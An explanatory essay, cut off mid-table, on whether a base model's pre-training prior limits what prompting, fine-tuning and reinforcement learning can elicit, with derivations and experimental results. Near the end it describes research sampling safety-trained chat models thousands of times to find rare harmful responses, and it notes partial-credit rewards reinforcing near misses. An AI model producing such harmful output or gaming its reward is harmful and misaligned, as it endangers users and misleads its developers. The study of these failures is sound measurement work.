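# Does Pre-training Decide What Behaviour Can Be Elicited From a Language Model?

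## What a pre-training prior is, and three claims about what it limits

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what comes next in a text. Developers build one in two broad stages. During pre-training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers (the weights) to improve its predictions on a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model. Post-training uses far less data to turn the base model into something people can use, such as a chat assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

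The pre-training prior is the set of probabilities that a base model gives to possible continuations of a text before anyone trains it further. According to an influential argument, this prior limits what a developer can later elicit, or bring out, by prompting or further training. This can mean at least three things. The first is that certain behaviours are impossible to elicit. The second is only that rare behaviours take more prompting or training to elicit. The third is that the model will keep behaving like the base model in situations that later training didn't cover. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

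### From next words to behaviours

A base model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker.

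The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(end | x, y)

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over complete strings. A string's probability is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the string gets longer. Twenty tokens at 90% each multiply to about 12%, and twenty at 50% each to about one in a million. Even an ordinary, sensible sentence is therefore very unlikely to be generated word for word.

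That is why the probability of one exact response is seldom of interest. A behaviour, such as refusing a request or solving an equation, is a set of responses: all the strings that count as doing it. Its probability is the sum over that set,

P(B | x) = sum of P(y | x) over every response y in B

and it can be large even though every term is tiny. Nobody can carry out the sum exactly, since there are infinitely many strings. As Re and colleagues explain, the standard solution is to sample responses and average. Note also the x in the formula. A behaviour has no single probability under the prior; it has one for each prompt.

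### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer wants a language model to often produce the line from the film *Forrest Gump* that compares life to a box of chocolates. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how often several models in the open Qwen family produced it. In 10,000 samples from each model, Qwen2-7B (about seven billion weights) produced the line 3.5% of the time, Qwen3-1.7B about 0.5%, and Qwen3-8B never.

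Prompting changes x, the text so far, but not the weights. If x is a page of film trivia that breaks off at "Forrest Gump's most famous line is", the quotation presumably becomes far more likely, because the line is common in that context under the same prior.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's weights by training it to predict example responses token by token, much as in pre-training. The developer can take these examples from anywhere, so the method works even for a behaviour that the model never shows by itself. Clay and colleagues trained each model on a set of film quotes in which a fifth of the examples were the chocolates line and the rest were other quotes.

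Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the weights by trial and error, without showing the model a good answer. The model samples its own responses, a reward function scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the basic version of the film experiment the reward was sparse, meaning that only the complete line scored. A model that never samples the line therefore receives no reward to learn from.

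| Model | Line appears before training | After RL alone | After SFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% |

Developers often add a penalty to RL that keeps the model near its starting point, usually the KL divergence. To compute it, one samples responses from the trained model, divides each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities everywhere. If the trained model gave some probability to a response that had zero probability under the starting model, the divergence would be infinite, and no finite reward could offset it. It therefore matters whether a base model ever gives a response a probability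 of exactly zero.

### The claim that some behaviours are impossible

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the strong view that pre-training sets the ceiling on a model's performance, and that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability the model did not acquire during pre-training.

Taken literally, this fails because no behaviour has zero probability. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, since e raised to any power is positive, and the probability of a sequence is a product of these positive numbers, so it is positive too. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) calls this property full support and states it for recurrent networks, an older design, but the argument depends only on the softmax.

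In practice, some tokens do get a probability of zero, because many programs that generate text cut off the unlikely ones first. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes the common rules. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens that together make up p percent of the probability. Both set the probability of every other token to zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that sparsemax, a function that can replace the softmax, also assigns exactly zero to low-scoring tokens. The truncation rules are part of the sampling program, though, so a developer can switch them off.

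So nothing is strictly outside the prior. But this is a weak result, because it also holds for an untrained network. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 150,000 tokens gives any particular 18-token sentence a chance of about one in 10^93, which is still positive. If elicitation needed only a positive probability, pre-training would be pointless.

A defender of the strong view can fairly reply that a capability is more than a string. Being able to factor polynomials means giving correct answers across a family of problems, and a base model might do that so rarely that the difference from zero has no practical importance. But the defender must then claim that no post-training could raise such a tiny probability to a useful level, which is a claim about training rather than the softmax. It is hard to see why that would hold in general. SFT adjusts the same weights with much the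 same arithmetic as pre-training, so a developer with enough examples is in effect doing more pre-training. The claim might still hold for a particular method on a particular budget, but it would then be about the resources that training takes.

A model would be evidence against the sensible form of the impossibility claim if it failed on a family of problems in as many samples as anyone could practically draw, then reliably solved new problems from that family after post-training. Qwen3-8B's jump from 0.00% to 42.8% under SFT is weak evidence of this kind. Reciting one line is rote, and a model with a true success rate as high as 0.03% might well have no successes in 10,000 samples.

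### The claim that rare behaviours cost more

On the second reading, the rarer a behaviour is under the prior, the more it takes to elicit it. "More" can refer to either of two quantities, which behave very differently.

The probability p of a behaviour determines both how many samples it takes to find the behaviour and how much information it takes to specify it. A model needs 1/p attempts on average to show the behaviour once, which is about 28 for Qwen2-7B on the chocolates line and a little over 200 for Qwen3-1.7B. Making the behaviour certain requires a KL divergence of at least log₂(1/p) bits, or 4.8 and 7.7 bits for the same two models. A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion therefore takes about a billion samples to find by chance, but only 30 bits to specify. RL on a sparse reward needs those samples because the model must succeed by chance before training can reinforce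 the success, whereas a person who writes a demonstration supplies the information directly.

The table above fits this. In the RL column, the rarer the line was before training, the less often the model produced it afterwards: the model that started at 3.5% reached near-certainty, the one at 0.5% reached 10%, and the one at zero stayed there. ("Coverage" is the researchers' term for the probability of a successful response before training.) In the SFT column, the model that had never produced the line ended up producing it most often, and the results follow model size instead. Four models and one quotation are weak evidence, but they suggest that whether a rare behaviour is hard to train depends on the method. The reward matters too. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, the 0.5% model reached nearly 50%.

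The claim that rarer behaviours take more samples or examples to elicit is about a trend, so testing it requires behaviours with a wide range of starting probabilities. Evidence against it would be a set of such behaviours whose rarity, with the method held fixed, did not predict how many samples or examples they took. A single rare behaviour that took few would not be enough.

### The claim about what happens where training is silent

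Post-training covers only some of the situations that users bring to a model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one of the Qwen models on questions about cooking and tax, and a user then mentions having bought a box of chocolates. Nothing in the fine-tuning encouraged or discouraged quoting *Forrest Gump* in reply. According to the third reading, the base model's tendencies determine whether the model does so.

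This can be true even if every behaviour is easy to change. A developer who could remove a habit with fifty examples still has to know about the habit and think to write the examples. The claim about defaults may therefore be the most important of the three for safety, although it rarely comes up in the debate over whether RL teaches models anything new.

Some direct evidence comes from work by Tice and colleagues, cited in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), in which pre-training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI systems shifted how models behaved after post-training. *Behavioral Couplings* itself reports that training on documents can link two behaviours so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other, and that the link appears only under that fine-tuning. If this is common, part of what earlier training leaves behind is a disposition to generalise in certain ways, which sampling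 from the base model before fine-tuning would miss.

One could test the claim by giving identical post-training to two base models with clearly different habits, then comparing them in situations the post-training did not cover. If their habits no longer differed there, the claim would be wrong for those habits. A second test would give two copies of the same base model different post-training. If they then behaved differently in situations neither post-training covered, in ways that matched the post-training each received, that would also count as evidence against the claim, because it would mean post-training affects behaviour well beyond the cases it contains.

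### What a model can do and what it tends to do

These disagreements rest on a distinction between capabilities and propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the European Union's code also separates the two, listing capabilities such as offensive cyber skills and propensities such as lawlessness as distinct sources of systemic risk.

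*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the distinction between capability and propensity a mathematical form. The chance of success on a task rises steadily with capability. Too much or too little of a propensity can reduce it, so the chance of success is highest within an ideal band and falls on either side. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system that is too cautious takes the sure $10 and one that is too reckless gambles on the $500, so both miss the best option even if they can do the arithmetic. Across six families of models, measures of capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

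Capabilities and propensities call for different evidence. One clear success, if it wasn't luck, is strong evidence of a capability, however contrived the prompt. A failure is much weaker evidence against it, because another prompt might have worked. A propensity is measured by how often the behaviour occurs, so a single instance means little, and a prompt designed to provoke the behaviour spoils the measurement. The zero for Qwen3-8B is a rate under one set-up, so it is evidence about a propensity. Whether the model can produce the line at all is a separate question. Fine-tuning brought the line out quickly, so the model may well have had the capability already.

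The impossibility claim is about capabilities, and the claim about defaults is about propensities. The claim about how hard a behaviour is to elicit covers both, so it is where the two are most easily confused. Showing that a few examples can change a model's tone doesn't show that they can improve its algebra.

### Simulators and superficial alignment

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, a pseudonymous writer called janus published *Simulators*, an essay that shaped how many people in AI safety think about the prior. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* recounts that earlier theorists had sorted future AI systems into agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that a model like GPT is closer to a law of physics for text than to any of these. On this view, the model governs the characters in its output but need not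 share their aims, so it can write a villain's lines without having a villain's goals. The prior determines which characters are likely to appear in response to a given prompt. Later accounts of a model's character, such as the persona selection model, build on this idea.

A base model's prior isn't necessarily limited to what the people who wrote its training text could do, because predicting text can take more skill than writing it. For example, the training text may include a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the list started from the primes and multiplied them. To predict the list well, a model has to factor each number, which is much harder.

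The other source is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta and three universities. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples, without RL. They took 750 of the examples from online forums and similar sources and wrote the other 250 themselves. On 300 prompts, people judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google Bard's 58% of the time, and those of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with RL on human feedback, 65% of the time.

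Some smaller findings also concern defaults. The model could hold a conversation even though none of the 1,000 training examples contained one, a useful habit it carried over from pre-training. It was less dependable on harmful requests, which only 13 examples dealt with. It answered safely on 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, and was more likely to answer unsafely when the bad intent was implicit.

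The main objection is that human preference between chat answers mostly measures style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned the base model Llama-3 8B once on the 1,000 LIMA examples and once on 1,000 worked examples of school mathematics. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of a standard set of mathematics problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the same answers side by side, it chose the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time. They also found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more examples.

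This is strong evidence against the idea that a small set of examples is enough. It is less clear that it counts against the other half of the hypothesis, that the capability came from pre-training, because performance could improve steadily with more data whether post-training were teaching a new skill or slowly bringing out an old one. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025) takes a similar position. It rejects the word "superficial", since post-training changes far more than style, and accepts that post-training can teach new skills. But it argues that eliciting existing behaviours is much more efficient, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

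Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think the dispute has lasted because nobody defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They define a task's complexity, for a given target score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score, which can be measured with or without letting the program use a model's weights. The superficial alignment hypothesis then says that many tasks that need a very long program without a pre-trained model need only a short one with it. The true minimum is uncomputable, so experiments give only upper bounds, but some of these are low. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image, was enough to adapt a model to perform strongly on some of the tasks. Reaching the best scores with a base model could still take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut this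 by several orders of magnitude. In this form the hypothesis is a version of the cost claim, and post-training still has a large role.

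## Why reinforcement learning favours what a model already does

In the film-quote experiment, RL worked best on the models that already produced the line most often. Two mechanisms could explain this. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting probabilities. The model also learns from its own samples, so it can't learn from a response it never produces. A simple calculation shows that the sampling problem is much larger for rare behaviours.

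### What the KL penalty does

Take a single prompt. Let P₀(y) be the probability of response y under the starting model, P(y) its probability under the trained model, and r(y) its reward. RL with a KL penalty looks for the P that maximises

sum of P(y) × r(y) − β × sum of P(y) × ln(P(y) / P₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. The developer chooses β, the extra reward needed to justify each unit of divergence. With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

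To find the maximum, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from response b to response a. The average reward changes in proportion to r(a) − r(b). The divergence changes in proportion to ln(P(a)/P₀(a)) − ln(P(b)/P₀(b)), which comes from differentiating P × ln(P/P₀). At the maximum no such move can help, so the change in reward must equal β times the change in divergence for every pair of responses. It follows that r(y) − β × ln(P(y)/P₀(y)) has the same value for every y. Rearranging gives

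P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability of a response is its old probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward and rescaled. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other distribution does as well. For any P, the objective equals β times the difference between ln Z and the KL divergence from P to the distribution in the formula, and that divergence is zero only when the two are the same.

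Z drops out when one compares two responses:

P(a)/P(b) = P₀(a)/P₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If a and b earn the same reward, the exponential is one and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as after pre-training. In Dymetman's toy example, five possible responses have starting probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three are correct. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches 20%, 44%, 36%, 0% and 0%, which are the starting probabilities conditioned on the response being correct. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't change their probabilities relative to one another. This makes the claim about defaults precise, but only for the prompts used in training.

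### The Bayesian reading

The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence to give an updated probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that training with the penalty can be understood as Bayesian inference. Suppose that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r(y)) lies between zero and one and can serve as a probability. For example, if r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then exp(r(y)) is that probability. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each particular text, given that the text is inoffensive, and the result is the formula above with β set to 1. Training with the penalty approximates this distribution over texts with a neural network.

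Other values of β give the evidence more or less weight. Halving β squares the exponential, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the extremes, where a very weak penalty amounts to taking the reward as absolute truth and a strong one produces only a modest update.

On this reading, the base model is a prior in the statistician's sense, and RL updates it rather than replacing it. But this describes where training would end up if it worked perfectly. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, because either can go wrong without the other. They also admit that their Bayesian account leaves some regularities unexplained. For example, in one set of experiments they cite, average reward during training rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

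### A behaviour with a prior of one in a million

Suppose a behaviour has a probability of one in a million under the starting model and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. The formula multiplies the behaviour's odds by exp(1/β), so the result depends heavily on β.

| β | Probability of the behaviour at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | about 50% |
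| 0.05 | 99.8% |

A behaviour that starts at one in a million reaches even odds when exp(1/β) is about a million, which makes β about 0.072. For a behaviour that starts at 10%, a β of 0.46 is enough. The prior matters, but only through its logarithm. Making the one-in-a-million behaviour certain requires a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. A behaviour a thousand times rarer would require 20.7 nats, and would reach even odds at a β of 0.048. A developer who wants a rare behaviour badly enough can compensate by lowering β.

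If a model produces a behaviour in one of every million samples on average, the chance that 100,000 samples contain it at least once is only about 10% (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000). A 95% chance takes about three million samples, or about three billion if the behaviour is a thousand times rarer.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a basic form of RL in which each update is proportional to the reward of the sampled response, so the weights don't change until the model samples a successful response. Methods that compare each response's reward with its group's average also leave the weights unchanged when every response in the group scores zero, because no reward differs from the average.

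In terms of information theory, specifying the behaviour takes about 20 bits. A yes-or-no reward that is "yes" once in a million samples provides at most 0.00002 bits per sample on average, so collecting 20 bits would take roughly a million samples. Reinforcement learning is therefore likely to miss the behaviour, even though its objective would permit it.

### What researchers have proved about coverage

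Coverage, or the starting probability of success, decides how long this search takes. Several groups have tried to prove how much depends on it.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study Best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Their "coverage profile" compares a model with a distribution of good responses, such as the training data. It is the share of those responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the distribution does, so lower is better. They prove that, when the number of samples is proportional to N, Best-of-N falls short of the ideal by about this share. A low coverage profile is therefore both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work.

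A model can have a low prediction loss and still have poor coverage, because the loss is an average over all the training text and a rare behaviour hardly affects it. Suppose one document in a thousand shows some behaviour, and a model makes those documents a million times less likely than they should be. The average loss rises by only about 0.013 nats per document. Nobody would notice that rise in a loss curve, even though the behaviour's probability has fallen from one in a thousand to one in a billion.

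Chen and colleagues derive only a very weak guarantee from the loss. About exp(D/ε) samples are enough to bring the error of Best-of-N down to ε, where D is the KL divergence between the data and the model over whole responses. D tends to grow with response length. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, and reaching an error of 10% could then take e^50 samples, a 22-digit number. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. When N was large, coverage better predicted which saved version of the model would succeed.

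Their main theorem is more encouraging. It shows that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage anyway, and does so faster than it produces a low divergence. Because the loss is logarithmic, making a training example N times too unlikely raises the model's loss on that example by ln N. A model that did this to many examples could not have the lowest training loss, so training would not select it. This argument needs only a one-sided bound, so the result avoids the dependence on length that spoils the guarantee based on divergence.

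However, the theorem requires that some model in the class under study match the data distribution exactly, and that pre-training and post-training use the same kinds of prompt. Most importantly, the data must already contain successful responses to the task at a reasonable rate. In the example above, the model covers 99.9% of its data very well, so it passes the theorem's test but still misses the behaviour completely. The theorem supports only the claim that a model will usually cover what is common in its data.

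Chen and colleagues also say that the minimal conditions for RL are unknown. Their proof of necessity applies to Best-of-N, which, unlike RL, never changes the model.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study a setting closer to RL in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* A learning algorithm can find responses only by sampling from the model, and it can query the reward of any response it has found. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the ideal trained model raises the probability of any response. If that model produces the one-in-a-million behaviour half the time, the coefficient is 500,000. They assume that the language model's internal features are fixed and that training adjusts only a final linear layer.

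Under these assumptions, they prove that any algorithm must either query the rewards of a large share of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that grows with the coefficient. The proof considers a case where the base model rarely produces the one good response and the algorithm doesn't know which response that is. The algorithm can try parameter settings until one happens to favour the good response, which takes exponentially many attempts, or sample from the base model until that response appears.

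However, with rewards of at most 1, the proven minimum never exceeds about exp(1/(2β)), which is only about 1,000 when β is 0.072. The theorem therefore shows that poor coverage increases the work required, but not that it increases it by as much as naive sampling suggests.

Poor coverage increases the computation needed, but not necessarily the feedback. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm that draws a great many samples from the base model but requests a reward only when a response differs enough from those already scored, and the number of rewards it needs doesn't depend on coverage. Where checking answers is the expensive part, as it is with human graders, poor coverage may hurt less than it seems to.

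Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu reach a more pessimistic conclusion, probably because they study a stricter reward. Their model is also linear, but each prompt has one correct response and all others score zero. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, a simple form of RL can make that response nearly certain with a number of reward queries that grows in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. In the setting of Foster and colleagues, the reward varies smoothly with the features of a response, so even a poor response indicates where better ones lie, which doesn't happen with an all-or-nothing reward.

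Both papers identify working in smaller steps as a solution. A model with a 50% chance of getting each of 20 tokens right produces the whole response about once in a million attempts. But if a checker can approve or reject each token as it comes, the model needs about two attempts per token, or 40 in all. Foster and colleagues show that token-level coverage can be exponentially better than coverage of whole responses, and give an algorithm whose running time depends on token-level coverage. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that a reward after every token removes the exponential dependence on length. In their simulations, correct responses that started with a probability near zero stayed there when the reward scored only the finished response, but became more likely when it scored each step.

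### Raising and lowering the prior before training

All of these theorems concern simplified models. Clay and colleagues tested the role of the prior in real models by changing it. They applied the same RL to three versions of each model: the original, one trained with SFT to make the target behaviour more likely, and one trained to predict the target as badly as possible, to suppress the behaviour. Comparing versions of one model gives better evidence than comparing different models, which differ in many ways besides the prior.

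On the film quote, the raised versions of the four Qwen models started between 8% and 43%, and RL with a sparse reward took all of them above 92%. The suppressed versions started at 0% and stayed there. The contrast was clearest for Qwen3-8B, which ended at 100% with a raised prior and at 0% without one.

A second experiment used a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task was to count the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), which gives one family of 51 pairs and another of 67. Both families contain the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 117 rather than 118.

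They also tried a dense reward in both experiments. For the quote, it measured how many single-character edits separated the model's output from the target line. For the mathematics problem, a second language model gave each attempt partial credit for five steps of the solution, with later steps worth more.

| Task and model | Version | Before RL | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
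| Quote, Qwen2-7B | Unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quote, Qwen3-1.7B | Unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quote, Qwen2-1.5B | Unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quote, Qwen3-8B | Unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

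The formula from earlier in this section helps to explain the sparse results. For Qwen2-7B to go from 3.52% to 99.9%, the penalty must have been weak enough to let the odds grow by a factor of at least 27,000, which means a β of 0.098 or less. If the other models had the same β and the same reward, the optimum for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2-1.5B was also about 99%, but they reached only 10.0% and 0.71%. The penalty can't explain such a large gap, so successes were probably too rare for training to make much progress in the time it had.

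The sparse run on Qwen3-1.7B, which Clay and colleagues describe as a complete failure, produced a twentyfold improvement, from 0.48% to 10.0%. Even Qwen2-7B spent about 40 training steps on a plateau before its success rate rose sharply. A longer run might have taken the smaller model past the same plateau, in which case the result is evidence about how much training the model needs and only weak evidence about what it can learn.

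Factors other than the starting rate also affect how much a behaviour increases. With a sparse reward, the quote went from 3.52% to 99.9% in one model, while the mathematics problem went from 3.92% to only 10.2% in another. The model, the task and the training set-up all differed, so it is hard to say which of them caused the gap. Each mathematics figure also comes from only 128 attempts, so the rise under sparse reward is from 5 successes to 13, which luck might partly explain. The rise to 118 under dense reward is far too large for luck to explain.

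### What the dense reward supplied

Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with vanishing support in the base model, and that the limits other researchers have found in RL come from sparse rewards. The first claim seems stronger than their results support. The unmodified model already solved the mathematics problem about once in 25 attempts, which is rare but not vanishing. Dense reward never raised a success rate that started at 0.00%, either in the unmodified Qwen3-8B or in the suppressed models. The strongest evidence for their view is Qwen3-1.7B, which went from one success in about 200 attempts to nearly one in two.

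A more basic limit is that the people who wrote these dense rewards already knew the answer. Counting the edits between an output and a target line requires having the target line. The mathematics reward contained the five steps of the solution, the correct answer of 117, and a special score of 0.6 for the near miss of 118. These rewards supplied much more information per sample than a sparse reward, which supplies almost none, but the extra information came from people who had the solution. They could also have written a demonstration and used SFT.

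The experiment shows that RL can instil a rare behaviour that somebody can already describe, but not that RL can discover a behaviour nobody can describe.

The result is still not trivial, because the reward listed milestones without supplying the text that connects them, and some of the model's eventual solutions were valid but took a different path from the worked solution used in SFT. Some dense rewards also don't need a known solution. For example, a program can be scored by how many of its tests it passes, even if nobody has written one that passes them all. Whether such rewards are informative enough for hard problems is an open question, which can't be settled by training and testing on a single mathematics problem.

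Partial credit can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. On the quote, the raised Qwen3-1.7B ended up producing the exact line less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because a near copy scored almost as well. On the mathematics problem, the suppressed model never gave the right answer, 117, but its average score under dense reward climbed to about 0.6. A response could earn that score by completing all five steps without the right final answer, or by answering 118. The suppression may have blocked the number 117 but left the model able to do most of the mathematics.

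### Where the derivation stops applying

The formula assumes a fixed KL penalty, a fixed starting model, and a trained model that can assign any probabilities to its outputs. Actual training often violates each of these assumptions.

According to Dymetman, some recent work drops the KL penalty on the grounds that it holds back long chains of reasoning. The objective then no longer includes the prior. If the reward is either 0 or 1, every distribution that always succeeds is equally good, including one that only repeats a single correct answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that when one response has the highest reward, even a perfect search without a penalty leads the model to produce only that response. The outcome can be worse when rewards are noisy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this case and finds that without a penalty the share of wrong answers goes to either zero or one, whereas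 any positive penalty makes it settle in between.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the prior stops mattering without a penalty. It still determines what the model samples first. Suppose two answers are both correct, and the model gives one of them 20% and the other 2%. The first turns up ten times as often, so training reinforces it ten times as often, and the gap between them tends to widen. With the penalty, the optimum would have kept the ratio at ten to one. Removing the penalty can therefore favour the model's existing habits even more strongly. (Whether RL costs models solutions they once had is part of the dispute over pass@k.)

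A weak penalty can have a similar effect, because a real network can only approximate the ideal distribution. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates in the toy example with five responses. One succeeds 93% of the time and keeps almost the original mix of correct answers. The other succeeds 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. Calculating the objective for both shows that the narrow candidate ranks higher once β falls below about 0.064. Lowering β to allow a rare behaviour can therefore remove much of the variety in the model's responses.

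*Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a set threshold. So even without a penalty, a short run tends to leave the model close to where it started.

Repeated rounds of training weaken the prior's influence more. If each round penalises divergence from the latest model instead of the original one, each round multiplies the odds by another factor of exp(1/β). After n rounds the result is the same as a single round with a penalty of β/n, so the total movement has no limit even though no single round moves the model far. With a β of 1, one round barely affects the one-in-a-million behaviour, but fourteen rounds would raise its probability to about 55%.

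Some procedures include the original model in their formula to keep the trained model close to it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO, a widely used RL method, as a series of rounds in which each result depends on both the original model and the previous round's model. Under mild assumptions, the success rate converges to a fixed value that is always higher than the original model's.

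Each round of training also changes which responses the model samples. The tenth round samples from the model that the ninth produced, so the search depends on the current model's coverage rather than the base model's. The derivation treats the probability of each response as independently adjustable, but in a network the same weights affect all of them. Rewarding easy problems can therefore make a solution to a harder one more likely before the model has ever produced it. How far this can go depends on how training generalises from one problem to another, which neither the formula nor the base model's coverage determines.

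## Testing a prior by prompting and sampling

How much RL can do depends partly on how often a model already succeeds. The simplest way to measure this is to sample the model many times, without changing its weights, and count the successes. This works well for common behaviours, but rare ones need more sophisticated methods. Much of the research on rare behaviours uses chat models, because developers want to know which behaviours remain after safety training. Most of the methods also work on base models, since they need only the probabilities that a model assigns to text.

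### Counting successes

If a model attempts a problem n times and succeeds c times, c/n estimates its chance of success on a single attempt. Researchers often want pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 50 tries, most users who ask once will get a wrong answer, but an RL run that samples hundreds of responses will produce several correct ones.

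The standard estimate, which Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, credits to a 2021 paper, is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no success. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed and k is 3, there are 120 possible groups and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

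A simpler calculation would treat c/n as the true success rate, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, or about 49%. This estimate is too low on average because pass@k rises steeply at low success rates and then flattens. Underestimating the success rate therefore lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The formula with groups avoids this bias because every group of k attempts is a fair trial.

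The formula can't be used when k is larger than n. With no successes it gives zero for every k, even if the model would probably succeed with more samples. A single value of k also shows little about how a model's abilities are spread across problems. One model might always solve half of a set of problems and never the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@10 is 50% and 99.9% respectively. Yue and others based their argument about RL and reasoning on how pass@k changes as k grows.

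### What zero successes can rule out

If a behaviour has probability p in each sample, the chance that it appears in none of n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the behaviour never appears, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/n.

For 1,000 failures the limit is 0.3%, so they can't rule out a rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts. Ten successes in 10,000 attempts are still compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

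Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a small sample can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained chat models, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around that training). They first generated one response per request by choosing the most likely token at every step. Then they generated 10,000 responses per request by sampling each token according to the model's own probabilities.

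| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
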